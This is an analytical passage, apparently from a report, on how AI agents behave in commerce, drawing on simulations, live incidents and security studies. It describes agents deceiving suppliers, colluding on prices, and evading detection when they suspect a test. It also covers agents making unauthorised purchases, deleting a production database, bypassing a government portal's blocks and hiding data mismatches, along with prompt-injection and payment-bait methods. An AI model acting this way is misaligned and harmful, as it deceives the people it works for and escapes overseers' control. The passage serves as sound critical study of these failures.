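With only 12 runs per model, the gap between 75% and 33% is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Even if the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent around six times as many emails to other agents. Andon checked for this and found that the share of Fable 5's emails that tried to coordinate was still more than double the other model's. Fable 5 was therefore probably more inclined to collude, but the two percentages shouldn't be treated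 as stable properties of the models.

In the newest detailed results, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 played four games, compared with six for Opus 5, and faced different rivals, which could explain part of the change. But Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and refused each time, which suggests that the model itself changed.

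All three still deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda but told another it was paying $1.00, a discount it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. GPT-6 Sol lied to a supplier, which Andon had not seen a GPT model do before, and kept goods it had never paid for. xAI's Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries.

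Models often misremember prices, so Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. That is a stricter standard than most press accounts apply to people. Applying it requires logs that only Andon has in full, although it quotes from them at length in its posts.

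### A record from the wrong test

Some coverage of Opus 5 mixed up the two tests. TechRepublic wrote that the model had set a record of $11,182 in a year of "competitive vending machine operation". Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), which relied on another outlet's report, described the three-way contest and gave $11,182 as its highest average.

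The figure comes from the solo test, where Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 over five runs. In the Arena, TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. TechRepublic's article correctly identifies Sol as the winner further down, where it mentions that Sol paid $655 in refunds "and still won". TechFeed also gives the right order in its text, but the headline of the article it was summarising said that Opus 5 colluded "to win".

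The correction changes the lesson readers will draw. The agent that broke the most promises came second, about $400 behind the winner. In the mistaken version, it beat its closest rival by nearly $4,000, and readers will conclude that cheating is profitable. The winner also behaved badly, since it proposed the price floor and immediately undercut it, but it broke far fewer truces and paid its unhappy customers.

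Cartels cannot have contributed to Opus 5's $11,182 either, because the solo test has nobody to collude with. Lying to suppliers may have helped. The record was also narrow. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7's average of $10,937 by only $245, and Andon gives a margin of plus or minus $2,094 for Opus 5's score, so another five runs could easily have reversed the order.

Refusing refunds seems to have made little difference either. If Sol's $655 in refunds covered the same six games, it paid about $110 a game, which is small compared with a balance of $7,400.

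### Anthropic's response

Anthropic has discussed the tests in its system cards, the long documents that labs publish with new models. It reported the Vending-Bench result in the card for Opus 4.6, according to a newsletter from the business magazine Inc. In the card for Opus 4.8, it explained that the weaker score came partly from poor resistance to hostile agents. Andon's co-founder wrote that he was pleased his company's findings had "played a small part", in a post that the link site Backlist collected.

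This is a good way for a vendor to respond to bad news, but it makes later scores harder to interpret. If a lab trains its models to avoid behaviour it knows Andon looks for, they may improve more on the test than elsewhere. The September results are consistent with that worry but do not prove it. Opus 5.5 had stopped forming cartels, the most publicised fault, but still lied to suppliers.

The two companies' reports from July can both be right, though they seemed to contradict each other. According to TechFeed, Anthropic said when it released Opus 5 that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The story of the 11 broken truces came out five days later. Anthropic's audits cover many situations, while the Arena combines a profit target, rivals and a management that never acts. A model can be more honest on average and still behave badly in that combination.

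Andon has an interest in finding such cases, because it sells evaluations to AI labs and an audit that found nothing new would be hard to sell. But it has also reported good behaviour, which it would not have done if it only wanted scandals. It published a post headlined "Better Alignment" about Opus 4.8, and for months it used GPT models as its example of success without misconduct.

### Whether the models knew

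Several of these models worked out that they were in a simulation. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 did so. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it expected the program to punish collusion, which gives little reason to expect that it would also behave well when unmonitored. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused on the grounds that "ethics and integrity matter more".

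One could therefore dismiss the results as play-acting, since a person who robs a bank in a video game isn't a bank robber. Fable 5 reasoned the same way when it considered skipping a payment to a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

But that doesn't explain what it would and wouldn't do. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon tried to make it. If it had believed that nothing in the simulation mattered, it would have had no reason to refuse. It also called price-fixing wrong "even in a simulation" but later proposed it under another name. Andon speculates that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect, and cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

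Petersson answers the objection by saying that nobody has established whether models separate tests from real work as reliably as people separate games from life. He's right. An agent that mistakes a real shop for a test might cheat real suppliers, and one that suspects a test might behave better than usual because it expects to be watched. Andon could learn more by comparing runs in which the model mentions the simulation with runs in which it doesn't, although a model may also recognise a simulation without mentioning it.

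### Markets built by Microsoft, economists and Visa

Other researchers have built simpler markets, which makes it easier to see what causes what.

Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace in November 2025, with open code so that others could repeat the work. In its first experiments, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents on tasks such as ordering from restaurants. The customer agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Answering quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality.

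The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customer agents, with methods ranging from fake credentials to prompt injection. Under prompt injection, OpenAI's GPT-4o sent all its payments to the manipulative businesses, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every method. Microsoft sells GPT-4o as well as agents and cloud services, and it would benefit from a market in which agents do the shopping. The GPT-4o result went against those interests, which makes it easier to believe. Both models are now well out of date, and the tendency to accept the first offer is probably the finding to test again.

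The best-known academic experiment on agents rigging prices is *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each could see past prices and its own sales, and left notes for itself. They couldn't send each other messages, and their instructions didn't mention collusion. Prices still settled above the competitive level.

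The economists then changed a few phrases in the instructions. When the instructions stressed long-term profit, prices came close to what a monopolist would charge. When they included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, prices fell, though not all the way to the competitive level. The agents' notes suggested that they kept prices up because they were worried about starting a price war. This is more troubling for competition law than the Arena's cartels because there are no emails recording an agreement.

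Later experiments found similar behaviour in other markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Ryan Lin and colleagues, 2024), agents competing in several products at once divided the products among themselves. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), simulated sellers colluded more in runs where they could talk to each other. So the Arena's email system probably makes cartels more common, but the earlier experiment shows that agents can keep prices high without it.

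These researchers were not selling agents or protection against them, though they had the usual academic reason to prefer a striking result. Markets with two sellers and a simple demand formula are also much simpler than the one a supermarket operates in. But the researchers can control the conditions, so that two sets of runs differ only in the wording of an instruction or in whether the agents can talk.

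Visa, the card network, tested 22 models in November 2026, and about 42 to 43% of the runs failed. Visa earns fees when people pay by card, including through an agent, and it offers tools meant to make such payments safe, so a high failure rate helps it promote those tools. Because the figure is an overall rate for 22 models, a shop that uses one of them can't apply it to its own agent, which may be much better or worse than the average. The shop's tasks may also be easier than the ones Visa chose.

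### Does an order to make money cause the cheating?

According to Manthorpe, Andon told its agents to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance. The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 add that the balance is all that counts. Many readers will feel that a model that then lies to a supplier has only done what it was told.

The instruction surely plays some part. GPT-4's prices moved when the economists changed a few phrases but kept the model and the market the same. TechRepublic also mentions a test of AI managers, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. A plain ban on lying to suppliers would probably have some effect in Vending-Bench too.

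But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because models given the same goal behaved differently. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and didn't lie. Opus 5 joined cartels in every game, and two months later its successor joined none. A profit target doesn't reliably make an agent ruthless in a real shop either, since Anthropic also told the AI agent running its office shop to make a profit, and the agent gave away a tungsten cube.

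The target is fairly realistic. Businesses often tell managers to make money, and some pay them by results. But most don't add that nothing else counts, or send every complaint to an automatic reply. A human manager also usually has a contract, a staff handbook and some fear of prosecution. The results are best read as describing what an agent may do if a deployer gives it a target but leaves out such limits. The warning is useful because some deployers will do this.

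Andon could settle much of the argument for about $5,000. It says one simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, so that sum would cover ten Opus 5.5 runs, five with the current instructions and five with an added sentence forbidding false statements to suppliers. If the lies stopped, deployers would know to include that sentence. If they continued, the objection would be much weaker.

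### How often it would happen in a real shop

The designers of a simulation decide how many temptations an agent meets, so even a perfect set of runs wouldn't show how often agents fix prices in real businesses. In the Arena, each agent has a couple of rivals at the same location, can email them, and faces customers who will switch sellers to save a cent. Removing any of these conditions would probably change the rate of price-fixing, and many real shop agents can't write to a competitor.

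The unit of measurement is also a problem. Andon reports cartels in all six of Opus 5's games, but each game is a simulated year with thousands of messages, and one agreement is enough for a game to count. The same agent could therefore score 100% when measured by year and a tiny fraction of 1% when measured by message. A deployer would want to know the number of improper agreements per thousand messages or per month of trading.

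A simulation also supplies things that a real business has to find for itself. The simulated vending machine has customers from the start, and they will buy a Coke if the price is reasonable. Andon Labs' newer test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, doesn't supply customers. Agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. In early December 2026, a business called Same Day Funeral Programs had made two sales and lost $503. Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177, and Tacky & Bright had not yet sold anything.

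## Accounts from users and companies after failures in live use

When an agent fails in ordinary use, nobody has arranged to record it. The user may have screenshots and a card statement, the shop has the order, and the vendor has the log. An account is much easier to believe when two of these parties agree on what happened despite having different interests.

### Eggs, Davos and more eggs

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator was an early agent that worked through its own web browser. Fowler logged in to his grocery accounts so that it could search them, which also let it use the cards saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then went to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Fees and a tip brought the bill to $31.43.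 Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone, as he wrote in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

There is little reason to doubt this account. The card was charged, the eggs arrived, and OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which require the user's confirmation before any purchase. The order was clearly unauthorised, which never happened in the famous shop trials. OpenAI also admitted more than it had to by saying it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so Fowler's order was probably not the only one, though the company gave no number. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* covers the same purchase but relies on Fowler's article alone, so it does not independently confirm the account.

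Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the agent bought the eggs. At the first shop, Fowler had told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It may have treated that as permission to fill a basket at any shop and then pay for it, but confirming this would require the log. The agent's report of the purchase was no help, because it misstated the total as $19.68.

The account of the Davos speaking slot is much less detailed. Sebastian Heyneman, a San Francisco start-up founder, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, which took the story from The New York Times. The agent came from Tasklet, whose founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions.

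Lee was talking about such problems in general and did not cite Heyneman's log. His explanation may be right, but it is not obvious which instructions conflicted. A request for a speaking slot with no budget attached would be incomplete, not contradictory. It is also unclear whether the agent signed anything or only negotiated a price, and whether any money was paid. Until someone answers those questions, the story shouldn't count as a $30,000 loss.

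Tasklet benefits from blaming the prompt, since that makes the user responsible. But Lee, its founder, also told CBS that agents are "fundamentally hard to trust" and that his company doesn't recommend them for shopping, which he would not have said if he cared only about sales.

The most recent of these purchases is known only from screenshots. In November 2026 Matt Smith, of the investment firm Rebellionaire, posted an exchange with an agent that he had given a photo of his shopping list. Four cartons of 18 eggs had arrived at his house, though eggs were not on the list. According to the headline of *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why* (Landymore, 2026), the agent ordered them, but in the screenshot the agent refers to "the cart you checked out". If that is accurate, Smith approved the purchase himself without noticing the eggs, so the order was wrong but authorised.

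Operator failed by skipping the confirmation step. Smith apparently had a confirmation step and still received the eggs. A company that relies on staff to approve an agent's orders should expect some employees to approve a long order without reading it.

The article names neither the agent nor its vendor, so readers can't ask the company for its account. The shop's record of the cart could show when someone added the eggs and from which device. Smith had little to gain by inventing the story, and little depends on whether it is true, so most readers can reasonably accept it, though it would be a poor basis for any claim about a particular product.

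### A typo and a false price rise

In 2026, the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer to say that a bamboo subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The email contained a typo, and $69.50 still bought 48 rolls. When the customer questioned the change, an AI agent wrote a reply signed by the "Customer Happiness Team" that apologised for unclear messaging and confirmed the incorrect price.

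The mistake made a rise of about 5% per roll look like 111%. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the news site SmartCompany printed images of both messages, and that a company spokesperson confirmed the typo and the agent's false reply. The customer and the company had opposite interests but agreed on all the important facts, so the evidence for this account is better than for most of the famous stories.

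They agree less about the cause, because the company never explained it in detail. It told SmartCompany that it had shut the agent down immediately, then found and fixed the root cause. The agent may have had no access to the price list and relied on the company's own email, as a new employee might have done. Or it may have had the right price and agreed with the customer anyway, which would be a worse fault and harder to repair. Mitchell's headline says the agent lied, but that is accurate only if it had the right price, which Andon requires before it counts a false statement as a lie.

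In this incident, which was not price manipulation in either sense, the company risked losing a loyal customer over a price rise that didn't exist. Such a loss would be almost impossible to find in the accounts, because a cancelled subscription looks the same whatever the reason. This customer wrote back and the press then took an interest, but if the customer had cancelled quietly, the company would have had nothing to investigate.

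### PocketOS and the database that came back

One of the most alarming accounts of 2026 changed within days. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. In late April its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A cloud company called Railway hosted the data. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, and IT Pro's *Nine seconds was all it took* set out Crane's first claims:

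- The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
- Without asking, it used a digital key it had found, which had nothing to do with the job, and deleted a storage volume to fix the problem. This took nine seconds.
- Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation, and Railway stored the backups on the volume that the agent deleted.
- The newest backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old, so three months of reservations were gone.

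The last claim turned out to be wrong, although Crane had good reason to believe it when he wrote it. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete. The rental firms had still suffered a serious disruption, but anyone who read only the first reports would think the bookings were permanently lost.

Railway's own account supports much of the rest of Crane's story. In a blog post four days after the deletion became public, the company acknowledged that a delete command sent through its programming interface had taken effect at once and that the customer could not undo it. Customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, and Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface. This part of Crane's story is fairly reliable because Railway had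 little reason to admit a flaw in its own product unless it was true.

The argument over blame continued after the data came back. Crane criticised Cursor, but he criticised Railway more because he thought its design put every customer at risk. He maintained that PocketOS had followed the vendors' setup recommendations. When others on social media replied that he had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it."

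Both sides are partly right, because an agent can only find a key that somebody has left within its reach. The loss required an agent that guessed, a key with too much power, a delete command with no delay, and backups in the wrong place. If any one of these had been different, PocketOS would probably have avoided the loss. A complete log could show where the key was and whether the project rules forbade deletions, but not how much of the blame belongs to Cursor and how much to Crane, which depends on what each owed the other.

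### An agent's confession

Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it produced what he called a written confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane took this as proof that the safeguards had failed. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, which sells access controls, called the explanation "revealing" and concluded from it that the real problem was access control.

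The agent's confession is weaker evidence than it looks. A model asked to explain an earlier action can't reliably look back at the calculations that produced it. Instead, it writes new text based on the text available to it, which may include the record of what it did, the rules it had and an angry question. The resulting explanation can fit the record and still be wrong about the cause.

A model can give a wrong account of how it reached a correct answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the one. That model is old now and the task was tiny,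 but an agent explaining why it deleted a database has a more complicated action to account for, and the user is pushing it harder towards a particular kind of answer.

An agent's explanation of a failure depends heavily on how the user presses it. Smith's agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on his list. When he pointed out that there was no such line, it replied that it had added eggs "without any reason". The agent gave the second explanation only because he objected, and it is no better supported than the first.

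Mitchell also describes a YouTube creator, Daniel Fisk Bennett, who suspected that Facebook's support agent was only pretending to pass his request to a person. The agent insisted that it was escalating the request and gave him a case number. When Bennett asked whether it had misled him on purpose by claiming to have created a ticket, it answered, "Yeah, kinda," and wrote that it had made the number up. That may well be true, but Bennett's question had already suggested the answer. The agent's replies can't establish whether it meant to deceive him, though Facebook's ticket records would show whether a ticket existed.

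Agents also make false statements about plain facts after a failure. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted data from the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, and told him that rolling the database back would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on it.

An agent's confession can still give an investigator claims to check. The PocketOS agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation before running the command, and an investigator could use the log to check whether it had opened those pages. The agent also wrote that it had wanted to fix the credential problem, which is plausible given what it was working on, but no log entry could confirm it.

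Text that an agent wrote before it acted deserves more weight, because nobody had accused it of anything yet. In the test-currency case, before the model spent the funds, it wrote about whether it had permission. That is much better evidence that it noticed the problem than an apology written in September would have been. But working notes can mislead too. IT-Online lists a case in which many instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, wrote themselves instructions to invent missing historical data and hide this from the user.

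### When the company blames a person

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed its incorrect advice, and for almost two hours engineers had access to sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident at the second-highest level of its severity scale, according to Futurism, which drew on reporting by The Information and The Verge.

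Meta denied that its agent was the cause. A spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, that the employee knew it was a bot, and that the engineer who acted on the answer should have made other checks. The spokesperson added that nobody had mishandled any user data.

The denial describes the same events as the reports and disputes only where the fault lay. In the trade press, IT Pro cited the incident as an example of human error, while Information Age described an agent that "triggered a security incident". Anyone counting agent failures would have to decide which account to follow.

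Meta's version leaves out the claim that looks worst for the agent, which is that it posted without permission. If that is true, the agent had overstepped before anyone acted on its advice, however good the advice was. A careful employee might have prevented the damage and made the incident less serious, but the agent's behavior would have been the same.

Amazon made a similar argument about the disruption involving its coding assistant Kiro, saying that any developer tool could have had the same result. Futurism reports that in a March meeting, Amazon's leaders admitted that changes made with AI were disrupting the company's main shopping business and promised more oversight. The shopping site and the cloud service are different systems, so the admission doesn't prove that Amazon was wrong about Kiro. But the company was tightening its controls on AI-written changes while telling the public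 that the use of AI was irrelevant, and how a company changes its practices after an incident is often better evidence of what it believes than its press statement.

These disputes would be easier to settle if companies reran the task many times. Meta could give the agent the same question a hundred times, with the same permissions, and count how often it posts without approval. If the agent did so in 60 runs, it would have a serious fault, whoever acted on the advice, but if it did so only once, Meta's emphasis on the engineer would look more reasonable.

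### How OpenAI chose its 19 cases

OpenAI has published more of its agents' misconduct than any of the companies above. By 16 October 2026, its disclosures page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The list isn't a record of failures among OpenAI's customers, and Martin reported that the first six incidents emerged largely while the company was developing and testing its systems. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI described those six as an initial set that reflected neither the full range nor the full severity of what its framework covers.

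Once an employee has flagged an incident, staff put it on one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a little more investigation within twelve, but has set no deadline for complex ones. Cases that affect someone outside the company go on the track with no deadline. This is reasonable, because publishing a weakness in somebody else's website before they have fixed it would invite attacks, but it leaves the incidents most likely to involve a customer, a supplier or a bank without a deadline for publication.

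The individual reports are more useful than most press statements. The one on the test-currency payment gives the dates of the event and its discovery, the task, the limits on what the model was allowed to do, extracts from its reasoning and the safeguards that OpenAI added. It also includes details that a company would be unlikely to make up. The model wrote a script to generate accounts from recovery phrases that developers commonly use, checked the balances of 362 addresses and picked one with enough test currency, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). But OpenAI selected the extracts, and outsiders can't compare them with the rest of the log.

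The disclosures contain little about prices or purchases. None of the first six involved either, and the payment in the October wallet case was in currency with no value. Some of the other cases would matter a great deal in business. In training, GPT-5.6 Sol invented missing figures and hid mismatches between sources. A model that did this in an accounts department could do real harm, which might not be discovered until an audit.

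The list also depends on what OpenAI's monitoring catches, so some incidents may be missing because OpenAI doesn't know about them. In one case that the company rated critical, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The model that OpenAI was using to grade the work did not consistently flag this behaviour. On 6 October, a different grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports about its own findings.

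Outsiders have found at least one failure that OpenAI knew about but had not disclosed. Agents that took over a German wiki left roughly 17,000 posts there, and independent researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could do this because the edit history was public. When an agent overpays a supplier, the only records outside the agent's company are in the supplier's private accounts.

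### The Medicare portal

The best-documented delay in reporting followed a breach in Australia. An internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it was blocked by a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent got around the blocks and read non-public files. The case did not involve a purchase, but it shows that a company can take a long time to report what its agent did, even when the victim is a government.

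| | Test-currency payment | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 26 June 2026 | 19 June 2026 |
| OpenAI finds out | 25 September | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | Not reported | 10 September |
| The public hears | 15 October, from OpenAI | 24 September, from the prime minister |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover the Medicare breach and another four to report it. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was necessary, since the review covered billions of runs. But if OpenAI had sent the agency a short warning first and the details later, the agency could have started its own checks in August.

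OpenAI emailed the warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Six days after the email, OpenAI published its new framework for disclosing incidents, along with six cases that did not include this one. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that the slow track explains the omission.

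The government had also missed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government ran the server and had its own records but learned of the intrusion only from OpenAI, and that the prime minister said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it. A business's suppliers and customers may also miss its agent's mistakes.

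The main dates were public by late September. More detail came out in November, when a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) turned them into a timeline, which also quotes OpenAI's first email to the agency. Readers can therefore compare what the company first told the victim in private with what it later told the public, which is rarely possible.

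OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether the model accessed credentials. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Less than three weeks later, it apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then saying the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI still had no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records.

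OpenAI may have written the email in good faith and found the credentials afterwards. "We found no evidence" covered only what it had found so far, and it was still searching. But the agency had to decide from that email how urgently to respond, and stolen credentials are a reason to change passwords the same day.

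## Case studies from security firms

Security firms write mostly about other companies' agents. Banks and shops hire them to investigate break-ins, or to attack a system before criminals do, and the firms publish some of what they find. They use "case study" and "research" for four things that deserve very different amounts of trust: incidents they investigated for a client, tests they ran on a product in live use, attacks they spotted on the internet, and stories that illustrate a risk and may be invented. Readers often have to work out which kind they are reading.

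### The accounting agent

The runaway accounting agent that Mandiant described in September 2026 belongs to the first kind. Churchill, whose own firm runs agents, gives the fullest retelling. The client, a global financial services provider, used the agent to reconcile its ledger, which means finding and resolving entries that don't match. It had let the agent read and change its billing databases.

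The agent came across a corrupted null value, a damaged entry in a field that should have been empty. The tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person, and each attempt made more paid requests to other software. Help Net Security reports that the loop also disrupted live transactions.

More than 15,000 calls for about $50,000 comes to roughly $3.30 a call, at more than four calls a second. That price is high but plausible. In the theft of AI access that ran up nearly a million dollars, the thieves' calls cost a little under $2 each. The speed is more surprising, because an agent that waited for each answer before trying again could hardly make four such calls a second. This one was probably running many attempts at once. If so, a limit on simultaneous calls would have slowed the damage even without a spending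 limit.

Mandiant bases its September edition on "frontline field observations" by its own staff and Google's threat researchers. Its case studies are fairly specific about what happened. In one, an attacker took over a software company developer's session with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. The attacker then spread a worm through about 100 of the company's code repositories. A specialist can judge whether this sequence is plausible, but Mandiant doesn't date the case, name the assistant or include an extract from a log.

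The accounts of the accounting story also omit important details. Neither Help Net Security nor Churchill gives the date, the model, the cloud provider, the person who stopped the agent or the amount the client finally paid. The provider's identity matters because Mandiant's owner, Google, sells both cloud services and AI models. The $50,000 may not have been the main loss, since an agent that can change billing records at a financial company could do far more damage by writing wrong entries. Neither account explains what "disrupting" transactions involved.

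Nobody attacked the agent, and Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault. This makes the story easier to believe, because Mandiant chose to publish a case that adversarial testing, one of its main services, might not have prevented. Churchill overstates this slightly, since a tester could easily give an agent some damaged records and watch what it does. But his remedy, a limit that the system checks before every paid call, suits this case. A cap of 200 calls would have kept the bill under $700.

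### A retailer's shopping assistant

A firm that tests a product itself doesn't have to rely on a client's logs or memory. In March 2026 researchers at Rein Security examined the AI shopping assistant of a major retailer, which compares products and answers shoppers' questions. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* sets out what they reported:

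1. The comparison feature fetched pages from other websites, so an attacker could plant instructions on a page and get the assistant to read them.
2. The app's ordinary search box had weaker filters than its chat window, and the researchers used it as their way in.
3. They obtained some of the assistant's internal instructions and details of its tools.
4. They wrote an input that, by their account, made the system behind the assistant run code of their choosing.
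5. They found keys for Google Maps in the app's decrypted traffic.

The fourth step is by far the most serious. Someone who can run code behind a shopping assistant may be able to reach prices, orders or customer records, depending on what that system connects to. Rein said it changed no production systems and saw no user data beyond its own session. That was responsible, but it means the test didn't show that anyone could have changed a price or placed an order. The fifth step hardly belongs in the chain, because a person who decrypts the app's traffic can see the keys without touching the assistant.

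Rein told the retailer about the problems on 13 March, the day after discovering them, and published its findings on 16 July. It said the retailer had still not fixed them after 125 days. Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, which also protected shoppers while the problems remained. But because the retailer was unnamed, it had no need to confirm or deny anything, and other researchers couldn't repeat the test, even though Rein had used only the public app.

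Rein set out to show that "gateways", filters that inspect what goes into a model and what comes out, are not enough to protect an agent. It concluded that companies should monitor what agents do internally, which favours the kind of product it sells. A test designed to expose a weakness can still find a real one, and Rein is right that these filters can't detect which tools an agent uses afterwards. But the retailer had filtered one input properly and neglected the other, the search box, so it could start with the cheaper fix of filtering that properly too.

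### Bait for agents that pay

Zscaler, a cloud security company, gave outsiders much more to check. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns of malicious websites and includes the sites' addresses, pictures of the hidden text and a cryptocurrency wallet number.

The first campaign targeted agents that help programmers. An agent looking for a certain piece of software would find a fake documentation page that the attackers had pushed up the search results. In text placed far off the edge of the screen, the attackers told the agent that it had hit an error because it lacked a $3 licence, a charge small enough that a company might never query it. They repeated the claim in the page's structured data, a machine-readable summary meant for search engines, which some agents may trust more than ordinary text. The page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency,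 and anyone who paid in cryptocurrency got a fake key.

Zscaler found the scam but did not show that anyone had fallen for it. The wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the scam asked for, and Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the exact amount would not have proved that an agent sent it, because the page showed human visitors the same payment options. Card payments would not appear in the wallet, but the payment company could count them, so it is better placed than Zscaler to find out whether there were victims.

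To test whether the bait could work, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two older Llama models from Meta, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler gave the agent no spending limit, instructed it to operate independently, and used fake money. It wrote that the results demonstrated "measurable real-world impact", but while the websites were real, the only payments it could attribute to agents took place in its own sandbox. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so the results don't show how likely a given agent is to pay.

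The second campaign, which involved no payment, imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text for AI models stated that the fake site was the official one and should rank first. Zscaler reported that two of the 26 models misjudged the site: GPT-5.4 when given the fake site alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when given the fake site alone. When Zscaler included the real DeBank site, every model identified the fake.

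Headlines soon omitted these distinctions. *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026) described the campaigns as active, and its title would lead readers to assume that agents had already paid the scammers. SC Media's headline, *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, gives the same impression, although the article's first sentence refers only to an "attempt to manipulate" agents. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor went further and mentioned financial losses.

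### A retailer that may not exist

Unlike these three cases, the one in Radware's *When Good AI Agents Go Bad* includes an agent that ordered goods nobody wanted. According to Radware, the retail chain BrightMart started using AI agents in 2025, and its customer feedback score rose by 17% in the first month. Radware says that a customer then talked one agent into revealing discount rules and access tokens, a free tool leaked suppliers' contracts, and a sales agent sent aggressive messages to people in financial difficulty.

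The most expensive failure involved an agent that forecast demand and triggered purchases for store managers. One evening a malformed dataset sent the agent into a loop, and it ran thousands of forecasts at once. By morning it had issued 4,200 unnecessary purchase orders and used up the month's AI budget. BrightMart had to pay its suppliers cancellation fees.

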